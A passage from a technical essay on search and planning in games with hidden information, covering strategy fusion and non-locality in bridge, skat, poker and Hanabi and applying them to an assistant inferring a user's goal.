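Brown and Sandholm use the game to criticize what they call unsafe endgame solving, a common method that assumes the opponent followed a strategy computed earlier, derives a belief from that strategy, and solves the rest of the game from there. Suppose the assumed strategy goes right three quarters of the time after heads and half the time after tails. Bayes' rule then gives heads a probability of 0.6, so the solver always guesses heads. The first player can then go right only after tails. She earns 0.5 after heads and 1 after tails, an average of 0.75, whereas best play by both sides gives her 0. The solver's belief was correct for the assumed strategy, but always guessing heads gave the first player a reason to abandon that strategy. Brown and Sandholm add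 that the method is simple and can sometimes work well in large games, though it has no guarantee.

### When both players want the same thing

In these examples, an opponent exploits the planner's narrow view. A user who shares the assistant's payoff doesn't want to exploit it, but still acts on private knowledge and so determines which situations the assistant faces.

Suppose a user brings a letter to an assistant. The user wants it proofread (goal A) with probability 0.6 and translated (goal B) with probability 0.4. The user can do the job alone or hand it over. Working alone, an A-user gets 8 points and a B-user, who barely knows the other language, gets 2. After a handover, the assistant sees only the letter and must pick one job. They both get 10 points if it picks the right job and 0 if it picks the wrong one.

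A search that starts at the handover with the original probabilities values proofreading at 6 and translating at 4, so the assistant proofreads. This is correct as long as everybody hands over their letters. But users soon learn what the assistant does. An A-user gets 10 points by handing over instead of 8. A B-user would get nothing, and so works alone for 2. The average is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$$

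If the assistant always translated, the users would sort themselves the other way, and the average would be 8.8.

| What the assistant does | A-users | B-users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proofreads | Hand over, 10 | Work alone, 2 | 6.8 |
| Always translates | Work alone, 8 | Hand over, 10 | 8.8 |

Translating is better because it adds 8 points to a B-user's result, while proofreading adds only 2 to an A-user's. If $p$ is the probability of goal A, then at $p = 0.6$ the expected gain is $0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$ points from translating and $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ from proofreading. Translating remains better until $p$ reaches 0.8, but the search from the handover switches to proofreading at 0.5. Between those values, the search's choice scores an average of $8 - 10p$ fewer points per letter than translating, or 2 fewer at $p = 0.6$.

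Both arrangements are Nash equilibria. When the assistant proofreads, an A-user who stopped handing over letters would lose 2 points, and so would a B-user who started. The assistant has no reason to change either, because everyone who hands over a letter wants it proofread. When the assistant translates, an A-user who handed over a letter would lose 8 points, as would a B-user who didn't, and the assistant would lose 10 by proofreading a letter it received.

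Nor does better inference help the assistant out of the worse one. After the users have adapted to its proofreading, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid \text{handover}) = \frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0} = 1$$

The assistant started out 60% sure that it should proofread and is now certain. Its belief is correct, and so are its values of 10 for proofreading and 0 for translating. Long proves more generally that if the players' strategies are fixed and the belief is correct, solving only the rest of a game gives every plan the payoff it would have in the whole game. But the theorem assumes the users' behavior is fixed, and the extra 2 points are available only if that behavior changes.

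The problem wouldn't show up in the assistant's records. Every handover earns 10 points in both arrangements, and 60% of people hand over their letters in the worse arrangement, compared with 40% in the better one. The B-users who struggle alone never appear in the records.

Occasional experiments would mislead the assistant too. If it translated a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the letters, a B-user would earn $10\varepsilon$ on average by handing over and would stay away until $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.2. A-users would earn $10(1-\varepsilon)$ and keep handing over until then. Nobody would change their behavior while the assistant translated fewer than one letter in five, and every experiment would lose 10 points. Switching entirely to translation would lower the average to 0.8 until the users noticed. The assistant could avoid most of this loss by announcing the new rule, if the users believed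 it.

Common interests thus remove the exploitation but create a problem that competitive games do not have. Brown and Sandholm note that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same value. Long adds that the players can take strategies from different equilibria without harm. Neither property holds in the letter example. If the assistant keeps proofreading while the users act as though it translates, A-users work alone and score 8 points, B-users hand over their letters and score 0, and the average is 4.8. Partners who search independently can end up mismatched in this way.

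*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) compares non-locality to a risk that even a single planner faces. A program that solves each decision when it comes up may follow one equilibrium at one decision and a different one at the next, and the combined strategy may not be an equilibrium.

The imaginary coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof would find the better arrangement, because it chooses instructions for the user and the assistant together. The users in this example are not trying to communicate, but a user who hands over a letter partly to convey the goal would create the same dependence.

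### How the two faults differ

Strategy fusion is a mistake about what the planner, or a simulated player, will know later. In the sales figures example, the user's behavior was fixed, and the error concerned only what came after the present decision.

The letter example contains no strategy fusion, because the assistant makes a single choice with nothing after it. The values of 6 and 4 are exact for its initial belief. The assistant's mistake is to treat the handover as a given event. Whether a handover means "please proofread this" or "please translate this" depends on what the assistant does with the letters it receives and what users can achieve without it, and a search that starts at the handover leaves out both.

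The remedies differ. A search that respected information sets to the end would correct the sales assistant, but in the letter example it would still choose to proofread if it started at the handover. A perfect model of who hands over letters would not correct the sales assistant, and in the letter example it would only confirm whichever rule was already in force.

Long reports that Frank and Basin concluded that non-locality can affect any method that considers only what follows the current position or information set, whether or not it uses determinization. An exact POMDP solver that took over at the handover would make the same choice as the shortcut. To prefer translation, a planner has to start before the user decides whether to hand over the letter and let that decision depend on the rule the planner is considering. It would then compare 6.8 with 8.8.

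## What the two faults cost in card games

Strategy fusion and non-locality make determinized planning suboptimal in theory, yet programs built on it play bridge and skat about as well as human experts. Long and colleagues called this a mystery, since a fundamentally wrong approach should not come close to human strength. The method does badly on problems that experts composed to teach a lesson, but the two faults seem to have little effect on its results over many ordinary deals.

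### GIB's record in bridge

In 1994, the bridge champion Bob Hamman said that bridge programs "would have to improve to be hopeless." Most programs of the time tried to recognize standard human techniques. GIB instead sampled deals and solved them, and it won the World Computer Bridge Championships in 1998 and 1999, as Bethe (2010) recounts in *The State of Automated Bridge Play*.

In *GIB*, Ginsberg used 180 practice problems from Bridge Master, a commercial program. They test declarer, who has promised to win a certain number of tricks (rounds in which each player plays one card). If declarer chooses a wrong line of play, the software rearranges the defenders' cards so that it fails, and a lucky guess therefore cannot succeed. The program GIB solved 100 of the problems, and Bridge Baron, an established commercial program, solved about a third as many.

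| Problems solved, out of 36 per level | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIB | 31 | 23 | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Bridge Baron | 16 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

GIB's results dip at level 3 and then recover. According to Ginsberg, the middle levels increasingly require declarer to combine several chances of success, which was GIB's main weakness. The hardest problems more often depend on intricate positions near the end of the play, which a search that sees all the cards is very good at finding. GIB discovered a maneuver that was new to the bridge literature.

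The program then entered an event at the 1998 world championships, which had harder problems of the same kind and a field of 34 of the world's best card players. It led at the halfway mark and finished twelfth.

Ginsberg also compared GIB with experts on ordinary deals. In records of top-level human competition, he counted how often a declarer's play turned a contract that could be made, with all the cards visible, into one that couldn't. GIB made such errors at similar rates when it played against itself. He warned that this measure slightly favors GIB, because human declarers often choose plays that are hard for defenders who can't see all the cards, and the measure doesn't count that benefit.

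More computing power would not have helped much. GIB sampled 500 deals per decision at the championships, and earlier tests had shown little or no benefit from extra time. Bouzy, Rimbaud and Ventos likewise report in *Recursive Monte Carlo Search for Bridge Card Play* that the method reaches a plateau in bridge, as the theory predicts. *Optimizing $\alpha\mu$* (2021) still called the method the state of the art for card games with hidden information.

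### Ginsberg's diagnosis

Ginsberg illustrates GIB's trouble with combined chances by a deal on which the queen of spades is equally likely to be in either defender's hand. Declarer has four lines of play:

| Line of play | GIB's estimate of success | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
| Play for West to hold the queen | 50% | 50% |
| Play for East to hold the queen | 50% | 50% |
| Postpone the guess | 100% | 50% |
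| Use a line that works in both cases | 100% | 100% |

The real chance of success for postponing the guess assumes that declarer learns nothing before making it. GIB can't distinguish the last two lines of play, so it picks between them at random and makes the contract 75% of the time, when it could always make it. This error is strategy fusion, and it arises even though no player needs to gather information.

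To reduce such errors, Ginsberg gave GIB's declarer a search that records the set of deals on which each line wins. According to Long and colleagues, this improved its results by only 0.1 International Match Points (IMPs) per deal. IMPs are the usual unit for comparing results on the same deal. An expert is better than an average club player by about 1.5 IMPs per deal, fifteen times that gain. Results on a single deal have a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs, so the standard error would fall to 0.1 IMPs only after roughly 3,000 deals.

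The 0.1 IMPs is only part of the loss caused by the two faults. Ginsberg's search could find optimal plans only for positions with about 32 cards or fewer, and GIB used an approximation for full deals. The search still assumed that the defenders could see every card.

Ginsberg thought it was reasonable in bridge to assume that the defenders have perfect information. The side with the stronger cards usually becomes declarer, so the defenders have fewer high cards and each can more easily work out what the other holds. Defenders can also signal to each other through the cards they play. After the first few tricks, human defenders play closer to the perfect-information standard than human declarers do, which makes the error in the assumption matter less.

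GIB's bidding had a different problem, a wrong model of the other players. The program chose close bids by simulating the rest of the auction, using a database of about 3,000 rules to predict the other players' bids. If the rules were too cautious, each partner would bid aggressively to make up for the other's expected caution, and together they would bid too high. If the rules contained a foolish response to some rare bid, GIB would make that bid often to exploit a predicted blunder that real opponents would not make. Because these mistakes come from the model of other players, we can learn little about strategy fusion or non-locality from GIB's bidding results.

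### Testing repairs on bridge problems

Frank et al. compared sampling with two new algorithms, *vector minimaxing* and *payoff-reduction minimaxing*. Both suit Frank and Basin's best-defense model, in which the opponent sees all the cards and chooses a strategy after the planner does, and the planner does not randomize.

Vector minimaxing keeps a list of payoffs for each position, with one payoff per world, and works backward from the end of the game. At the opponent's turn, it takes the lowest payoff in each world separately, because the opponent knows which world is true. At the planner's turn, it must choose one move for all worlds. If move $i$ leads to payoff $v_k^{(i)}$ in world $k$, and $b_k$ is the probability of that world, the algorithm keeps the whole list for the move that maximizes

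$$\sum_k b_k\, v_k^{(i)}$$

This prevents strategy fusion. But the algorithm still chooses each move based only on what can follow it, so it remains vulnerable to non-locality.

Payoff-reduction minimaxing adds a step to address this:

1. Solve each world separately, and record the value of every position where the opponent moves.
2. For each possible ending and each world, lower the payoff to the smallest value recorded at any opponent's turn on the way there. Leave it alone if it is already lower.
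3. Run vector minimaxing with the reduced payoffs.

The reduction removes wins that the opponent would never allow. In the three-world example from Cazenave and Ventos, vector minimaxing chooses the move with payoffs (0, 1, 1) at position D because it wins in more worlds than the move with payoffs (1, 0, 0). The planner's best result at E is (1, 0, 0), so the opponent's choice between D and E produces (0, 0, 0), a loss in every world.

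Solving the worlds separately shows that the opponent can win in Worlds 2 and 3 by choosing E. The reduction therefore changes (0, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0), and vector minimaxing now correctly chooses the World 1 move at D.

Payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95% of the bridge problems mentioned earlier, while sampling solved 66%. The problems came from an expert text, and the algorithm was accurate enough to expose five errors in it. Vector minimaxing also beat sampling, but Bethe describes the improvement as small and the loss of speed as unreasonable. Payoff-reduction minimaxing made far fewer errors but was also too slow for practical play.

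Preventing strategy fusion alone therefore helped little on these problems, and the large improvement came when the search also dealt with non-locality. The two faults interact, though, so the small gain may understate the harm from strategy fusion. In the three-world example, determinized planning correctly gives the opponent's choice a value of one third, since the planner can win only in World 1. Vector minimaxing lowers this value to zero. The small net improvement from vector minimaxing may therefore combine a real gain from removing strategy fusion with a new loss from excessive pessimism. Separating these effects would require an algorithm that fixes non-locality but leaves strategy fusion in place, and none of the three does this.

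The test also suited the new algorithms. Long points out that expert bridge books make the same assumptions as the best-defense model, so an algorithm that plans against opponents who see everything probably does better when judged by the textbook answers. Such an algorithm can reject a good move that works because real opponents lack information. Like Bridge Master, a textbook also contains many more instructive positions than an evening of ordinary bridge.

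### Three properties that predict the damage

To explain the method's success, Long and colleagues needed games they could solve exactly, but full card games were far too large. A skat player who has just picked up ten cards faces 42,678,636 possible arrangements of the remaining cards. Because a game can contain both faults without either causing a wrong move, they looked for simpler properties that make damaging errors likely.

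The artificial games had two players, and one player's win was the other's loss. Each player's private information was one of eight possible worlds, making 64 combinations. The players alternated for eight moves, choosing left or right each time and seeing each other's choices. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1. Three parameters, each between 0 and 1, controlled the games.

*Leaf correlation* is the probability that the two options at the last move have the same payoff. If it is 1, the last move never matters. If it is 0, one option always wins and the other always loses.

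*Bias* is the probability that two options with the same payoff are both wins for the first player. A bias near 0 or 1 produces large regions of the game where the same player wins almost regardless of how they play.

The *disambiguation factor* controls how quickly private information comes out. Each time a player is about to move, each of that player's information sets splits in half with this probability, and each half may then split again in the same way. A player who starts with eight worlds knows the true one after three splits. With a factor of 0.6, the player reaches that point on the third turn on average. With a factor of 0.3, it would take until the eighth turn on average, but each player has only four turns.

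For each combination of settings, the researchers generated 10,000 games and played each one twice, with the players swapping sides. The opponent followed a Nash equilibrium strategy computed by *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a strategy toward choices that would have done better. For comparison, a player who moved at random faced the same opponent.

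Determinized planning performed worst, and had the smallest advantage over random play, when leaf correlation was low. This is probably because it treats the critical decisions as still to come. More extreme bias helped somewhat when correlation was medium to low, but the effect was generally small.

Determinized planning lost least to the equilibrium player when the disambiguation factor was low or close to 1, and most in between. When play reveals almost no hidden information, luck decides much of the game, so even perfect play gains little and the random player also does fairly well. As the factor rises, the random player falls behind quickly, while determinized planning holds up much better. When the factor is close to 1, the players soon know everything, so the method's assumption that nothing is hidden is almost true.

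Low correlation can even help when the factor is between 0.7 and 0.9. The players learn the true world early, when a win is more likely to still be available for the determinized planner to find.

### Skat and Hearts

Long built a skat program called Kermit around determinized planning. In his thesis, he reports that it decisively beat earlier programs and played about as well as human experts. Besides search, Kermit's strengths included inferring hidden cards from the other players' behavior and using a learned evaluation for bidding. *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (2019) explains that such inference reduces non-locality by making the sampled deals fit the opponents' actions better. However, it also allows a clever opponent to mislead the program.

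Long and colleagues measured the losses directly in endgames. About 15% of skat games are still undecided with three tricks left. In 3,000 of these, determinized planning lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a CFR solution. Spread over all deals, this is

$$0.15 \times 0.42 = 0.063 \text{ points per deal}$$

A typical tournament has 180 deals per player, so endgame mistakes lose a player about 11.3 points in total. The standard deviation of a player's tournament score is 778 points, so these mistakes hardly affect who wins.

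This is good evidence about the last three tricks, when the players have seen most of the cards, but weak evidence about the rest of the game. CFR is also not guaranteed to find optimal play in three-player games, although the researchers say it often seems to. *Symmetries and Search in Trick-Taking Card Games* (Furtak, 2013) later used a complete skat program to play out the simulated deals, without showing every card to all the simulated players. The resulting program substantially outperformed the previous best, which suggests that determinized planning was losing more in earlier tricks than the endgame result implies.

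To estimate how much the two faults weaken play over whole games, Long and colleagues measured their three properties in 10,000 skat games of each type and 3,000 games of Hearts, another trick-taking game. They explored each game with random moves and examined the last decisions that offered a real choice. In both games, correlation ranged from 0.8 to nearly 1, and the disambiguation factor was close to 0.6. Bias varied more, because some hands are much stronger than others.

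In artificial games with skat's properties, determinized planning lost about 0.1 points per game against the equilibrium player. Since a win and a loss differ by 2 points, this is equivalent to losing five more games in every hundred. The method still scored about 0.4 points per game more than random play. These figures come from small artificial game trees, so they are only a prediction for skat itself.

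These properties fit the rules of trick-taking games. Every card a player plays rules out many deals, and the result is often settled before the last free choice. Poker differs in both respects, because betting does not directly expose cards and a final call or fold can decide who wins the pot.

### How an opponent can hide or expose the faults

Kuhn poker, the three-card game described earlier, has a disambiguation factor of 0, a correlation of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. Long and colleagues tested determinized planning and random play against two opponents, one that played a Nash equilibrium and one that knew the player's strategy and chose the best response to it. The results are average winnings per game, in chips.

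| Player | Against equilibrium play | Against the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Random, moving first | −0.161 | −0.417 |
| Random, moving second | −0.130 | −0.500 |
| Determinized, moving first | −0.056 | −0.083 |
| Determinized, moving second | 0.056 | −0.166 |

Against an equilibrium opponent, the determinized planner does as well as a perfect player. It still makes the mistake described earlier, always calling a raise when it holds the queen, but calling and folding are equally good against this opponent, so the mistake doesn't affect its score.

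An opponent who knows about the mistake can stop bluffing with the jack and always raise with the king. Over the six equally likely deals, this opponent loses 2 chips with the jack, breaks even with the queen and wins 3 with the king. The planner therefore loses an average of one chip every six games, which is the −0.166 in the table. Perfect play would have guaranteed an average win of 0.056 chips per game.

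The other experiments are limited because they did not measure what an opponent could gain by studying the program's habits. The artificial games used an equilibrium opponent, and the skat endgames compared determinized planning with an approximate equilibrium. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the loss could be substantially worse against an opponent who exploits those habits. They add that skat and Hearts lie at one extreme of their three properties and Kuhn poker at the other, and that they tested no real game in between.

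### What the properties would mean for an assistant

These results come from zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An assistant and its user want the same thing, so applying the results to an assistant requires an inference. Long listed non-adversarial settings as future work. The disambiguation factor's closest counterpart is how fast the user's behavior reveals the goal. Leaf correlation corresponds to whether the assistant's late choices still matter, and bias to how often a task turns out well or badly whatever the assistant does.

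The sales figures example can be extended to include the first two. Suppose that for a fraction $c$ of users either format is worth the full 10 points, but the assistant can't tell who these users are. The others want slides or a spreadsheet with equal probability, and the assistant learns which in time with probability $q$. Going ahead is then worth

$$10 - 5(1-c)(1-q)$$

Determinized planning still values going ahead at 10, and asking first is worth 9. If $c$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.6, the overestimate is 0.2 points and going ahead is the right choice. If both are zero, the overestimate is 5 points. Determinized planning makes the wrong choice whenever $(1-c)(1-q)$ is above 0.2. Either a quickly revealed goal or a late choice that seldom matters can be enough to make determinized planning safe.

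The low losses at low disambiguation probably do not carry over to assistants. In the artificial games, information sets split at random and no move served as a question, so when little information came out, even the equilibrium player had few ways to do better. When a user's behavior reveals nothing, a good planner can often still learn the goal by interrupting to ask. The shortcut may therefore lose most in the same conditions where it lost little in the artificial games.

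The rules of trick-taking games also set how quickly players reveal information, since everyone must play a card in every trick. But an assistant that takes over a user's whole task can cut off the evidence that the user's actions would give about their goal.

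## Errors in modelling a partner, with evidence from Hanabi

Most of the evidence from bridge and skat concerns opponents, but an assistant has a partner. Since 2015, researchers have used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which all players share one score, to study how programs work together. Their programs made two kinds of error in modeling a partner. The simulated partner may know things that the real one doesn't, and the search may choose moves that the real partner will misread.

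### How Hanabi works

The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players try to build one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for each card they place, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they can see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and regains one by discarding a card or playing a 5. The team also has three lives and loses one when a player plays a card that doesn't fit. The game ends when all three lives are gone or one round after the deck runs out.

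Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so players give them meaning beyond their literal content. Many groups agree that a hint about a single card means "play this now". A player told that one card is red will then play it without knowing its number. This works only if both players follow the convention.

Unlike in an assistance game, both players have private knowledge, since each sees the cards that the other needs to know about.

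Scores from different studies are not always comparable. Some researchers give a team zero if it loses all its lives, while others let it keep its points.

### A simulated partner who knows too much

*Information leakage* occurs when a simulated partner acts on knowledge that only the searching player has. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, describes the problem and the program he wrote to avoid it. The program won a Hanabi competition in 2018. It builds on an existing tree search that samples a possible deal for each simulated game and pools the results for situations a player cannot tell apart.

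Suppose Ann is choosing a move and sees that her partner Ben holds a red 2, which would fit on the red stack. Ann can't see her own hand or the deck, so her program samples those. Ben's red 2 is in the same position in every simulated game, and playing it always earns a point, so the program soon has the simulated Ben play it whether or not Ann has told him about it.

This makes hints look worthless. Suppose a hint token is worth 0.2 points to the team later, and the real Ben will play the red 2 only after a hint. Giving the hint is then worth 0.8 points, and doing something else is worth nothing. The program correctly values the hint at 0.8 but values doing something else at 1, so it never gives the hint.

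Goodman classifies the error as strategy fusion in the model of the partner. If Ben held a useless card in the same position, the program would predict that he'd leave it alone, although the real Ben couldn't tell the two situations apart. In Hanabi, the error makes a partner seem too capable, much as the skat program described earlier overestimated a defender by modelling him as able to see the soloist's hand.

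Hanabi is especially vulnerable to leaks of a player's private knowledge because that knowledge concerns the partner's hand, so a leak affects the partner's next move. In most card games, private knowledge concerns the player's own hand, and a leak matters only later in the search, after that player's next move.

More computing time doesn't help, because a longer search only makes the simulated partners better at using knowledge they shouldn't have. In Goodman's four-player games, the search scored about 3.9 points out of 25 at every time limit from 100 to 3,000 milliseconds per move. A simple rule-based player by van den Bergh and colleagues scored 17.2 in under a millisecond per move. It plays a card if it is 60% confident that the card will fit. Otherwise it discards a card it knows is useless, and if it has none, it hints about a card a partner can play.

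### Re-determinizing the partner's hand

Goodman's solution is to deal each simulated partner a new hand whenever that partner has to move. For Ann and Ben, it works like this:

1. At the start of each simulated game, deal Ann a random hand that fits the hints she has received.
2. When Ben's turn comes, set his real hand aside and deal him a random one that fits what *he* knows.
3. Choose a move for him and apply it to the random hand. If he plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses a life.
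4. Give him back his real cards as far as possible, and continue with the next player.
5. At the end, use the final score to update the value of each move the search tried.

Hints now affect what happens. Without a hint, Ben's card could be almost anything, and playing it will often lose a life. After Ann tells him that it is a 2, every random hand has a 2 in that position, and playing it succeeds more often if a 2 is the next card needed on several stacks.

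Goodman tested the method with two other changes. One was to finish each simulated game with van den Bergh and colleagues' rules instead of random moves. The other was to consider only moves suggested by a short list of rules, such as hinting about a playable card or playing a card that is at least 70% likely to fit. This cut the maximum number of moves considered from 32 to 9. The table shows average scores over 500 four-player games with 100 and then 3,000 milliseconds per move.

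| Moves considered | End of each simulated game | Ordinary search | Re-determinizing search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random | 3.9, 3.9 | 4.3, 5.2 |
| All | Rule-based | 11.4, 18.4 | 11.9, 18.5 |
| Restricted | Random | 9.5, 10.7 | 17.4, 18.1 |
| Restricted | Rule-based | 7.1, 9.0 | 17.4, 19.8 |

Leakage explains only part of the gap between 3.9 and 17.2, because re-determinizing alone raised the score to 5.2 at most. With up to 32 moves to consider, the search reached only three to five moves ahead, and the random players that finished each game ignored hints. With the restricted moves, re-determinizing added 7 to 11 points.

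Preventing leakage gave almost no advantage when the search considered all moves and used rule-based players to finish the simulated games. At 3,000 milliseconds, the scores were 18.36 and 18.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07, so the difference could easily be chance. In the ordinary search, the simulated partners still used leaked knowledge for the first few moves, but the rule-based players who took over responded to hints, so giving hints could show some benefit in the simulations. The harm from leakage depends heavily on the rest of the program.

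Re-determinizing can also move a simulation into a game that Ann knows is impossible. Suppose the random hand has a yellow 5 where Ben really holds the red 2, and the simulated Ben plays it. The yellow 5 then stays on the table for the rest of that simulated game, even if Ann can see the real yellow 5 elsewhere in Ben's hand, and the result still influences her choice. Goodman calls this a significant theoretical weakness. He speculates that it may explain why some scores fell slightly when the program had more time, though those declines were small enough to be chance.

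A related problem is that the method uses the random hand both to choose Ben's move and to determine the result, when only his choice should depend on what he doesn't know. If Ann tells Ben that one card is red, he learns the same thing whether it is the red 2, which fits, or a red 4, which doesn't, so the simulated results of playing it are also the same. The search therefore can't distinguish a hint that would earn a point from one that could lose a life. Some rules in the restricted set suggest hints about cards that Ann can see are playable, which may be one reason the restriction helped so much.

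A better simulation would choose Ben's move using only what Ben knows, then determine the result using the card that Ann can see.

### Searching from an agreed way of playing

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020) simulate partners in this way in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*. Their method, SPARTA, starts from a *blueprint policy*, an agreed strategy that specifies each player's move in every situation. The blueprint can be a handwritten program or a policy that a neural network has learned by playing with copies of itself. Facebook AI (2019) explained in its announcement of the work that even the best learned strategy has to cover every possible situation and sometimes chooses clearly bad moves. Search can correct some of these moves during play.

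In the simplest version, *single-agent search*, only one player searches and the others always follow the blueprint. If Ann is searching, she does the following:

1. She lists every hand she might hold, with its probability.
2. When Ben moves, she works out what the blueprint would have told him to do if he had seen each of these hands. She crosses out the hands that would have led to a different move.
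3. On her own turn, she tries each legal move in many simulated games, drawing her hand from the list each time. After that move, everyone follows the blueprint to the end, including Ann.
4. She chooses the move with the highest average score, but departs from the blueprint only if she expects to gain more than 0.05 points.

If $b(h)$ is the probability that Ann holds hand $h$, she estimates the value of move $a$ as

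$$Q(b,a) = \sum_h b(h)\, Q^{\pi}_h(a)$$

Determinized planning takes a similar average, but its scores assume that everyone plays perfectly with all cards visible. Here, $Q^{\pi}_h(a)$ is the score if Ann makes the move and everyone then follows the blueprint $\pi$. Players can follow the blueprint without seeing their own cards, so the team can achieve the average of these scores. The simulated Ben responds only to what he has seen and heard, so no hidden information leaks to him.

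The method searches for a better move now but avoids the earlier optimism by assuming that no one will improve on the blueprint later.

### When both players search independently

Ann's list of possible hands is accurate only if Ben follows the blueprint. Suppose the blueprint tells him to give a hint whenever Ann's newest card is playable, which it is half the time. Ben discards instead, so Ann concludes that the card is not playable.

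But suppose Ben is also searching, and in half the cases where her card is playable, he finds that discarding is better. The probability that the card is playable is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Ann believes it is zero and may throw the card away. Ben's discard might have been a good move if Ann had known how to interpret it. The meaning of his discard depends on what he would have done if Ann had held other cards, just as the meaning of a handover in the letter example depended on which users kept their letters. If Ben makes a move that the blueprint would not have chosen for any hand on her list, Ann crosses out every hand and has no belief left.

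In an extended version of the paper, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) measured what happens when both players search independently. To keep the list from becoming empty, they allowed for some uncertainty about whether the partner was following the blueprint. They also varied how much a player's expected score had to improve before the player departed from the blueprint. The blueprint was SmartBot, a hand-coded program that scores 22.99 without search and 24.21 when one player searches.

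| Minimum gain required | Uncertainty of 0.05 | Uncertainty of 0.1 | Uncertainty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.41 | 14.22 | 13.69 |
| 0.1 points | 23.62 | 23.48 | 22.41 |
| 0.2 points | 24.18 | 24.12 | 23.57 |
| 0.5 points | 24.02 | 24.01 | 23.83 |

When both players searched and departed from the blueprint for any expected gain, however small, the team scored about 9 points less than if neither had searched. Each departure looked like an improvement to the player making it, because the player calculated its value as if the partner would still have correct beliefs. Requiring an expected gain of 0.2 points prevented most of the harm, but the best result was still slightly below the score with one searcher. Greater uncertainty about the partner generally lowered the score, perhaps because the players then learned less from moves that did follow the blueprint.

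### How shared search restores the beliefs

Two players can both search safely if each can work out how the other chose a move. In SPARTA's *multi-agent search*, they agree beforehand on the blueprint, the search procedure and the random numbers. After Ann makes a move, Ben repeats her search. Her search used the cards in Ben's hand, which he can't see, so he has to run it for every hand he might hold. He rules out the hands for which Ann would have chosen a different move. Ann runs the same calculation so that their later searches stay consistent.

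Early in a two-player game, this could mean running nearly 10 million searches to interpret one move. The players therefore agree on a maximum number of possibilities. If there are more, Ben can postpone the calculation and follow the blueprint while Ann continues to search. Later hints and plays rule out many possibilities. Lerer and colleagues give the example of a hint that reduces 10 million to 100,000. Once the number is low enough, Ben works out what Ann's earlier moves meant and can search again.

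With a maximum of 10,000 possibilities, the players could search on 86% of turns, compared with 50% when only one player searched. Multi-agent search required about a thousand times as many simulated games as single-agent search, and one game of Hanabi took about 90 hours on a single processor core instead of 2.

Lerer and colleagues prove that neither version can score much worse than the blueprint on average if the number of simulations is large enough:

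$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{blueprint}} \;\ge\; -\frac{2T\Delta|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $T$ is the maximum number of turns, $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $N$ is the number of simulated games per decision. The proof considers one turn at a time. If the searcher's beliefs are correct, the chosen move is at least as good as the blueprint's, except for sampling error. Sampling errors can add up over the game, so the bound contains $T$.

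The bound is too loose to guarantee much in practice. For a game scored from 0 to 25, with 60 turns, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations per decision, it allows a loss of 600 points. But the allowed loss shrinks toward zero with more simulations, unlike the error from strategy fusion. Independent search has no such guarantee because the players' beliefs are wrong.

The measured results were much better than the bound guarantees. The previous record in two-player Hanabi was 24.08, set by a learned policy called the Simplified Action Decoder. With this policy as the blueprint, single-agent search scored 24.53 and shared search scored 24.61. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 71.1% with single-agent search and 75.5% with shared search. Most of the improvement came from letting one player search. Search also raised the scores of every other blueprint the researchers tested, including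 handwritten ones.

### Later improvements

SPARTA can't find a pair of moves that helps only if both players depart from the blueprint. Suppose an unusual discard by Ann would help only if Ben responded with an unusual play. When Ann searches, she assumes Ben will follow the blueprint, so she rejects the discard. Similarly, in the letter example, translating was better only if users changed which letters they handed over.

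*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for such joint changes that briefly retrains the blueprint's neural network during the game. The search uses only information that both players have, so in principle each could repeat it, but in the experiments the researchers ran it once and gave both players the result. It scored 24.62 in ordinary Hanabi, compared with 24.61 for shared SPARTA on the same blueprint, a difference too small to show which is better. In a harder version with only two hint tokens, it scored 23.76 and shared SPARTA scored 23.67, with perfect scores in 31% and 27% of games respectively. The method took 180 seconds per move.

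Other researchers made independent search work by keeping it close to the blueprint. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, choose actions with probability

$$P(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the blueprint gives to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is its value according to the search. A larger $\lambda$ keeps play closer to the blueprint. Suppose the blueprint gives a hint 90% of the time and discards 10% of the time. Discarding becomes more likely than hinting only if the search values it more than $\lambda \ln 9$ points higher, which is 1.1 points when $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the blueprint's probabilities were 60% and 40%, a difference of 0.2 points would be enough. Unlike a fixed minimum gain, this rule demands more from moves that the partner would find more surprising.

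The blueprint was trained to imitate people on about 236,000 games from an online platform, and it scored 19.72 when it always chose its most probable move. Ordinary search by one player raised the score to 22.78, but independent search by both players raised it only to 19.98. With $\lambda$ set to 0.5, search by one player scored 23.07 and search by both scored 23.72. Each searcher still wrongly assumed that the other was following the blueprint, but the assumption was accurate enough that search by both players did better than search by one.

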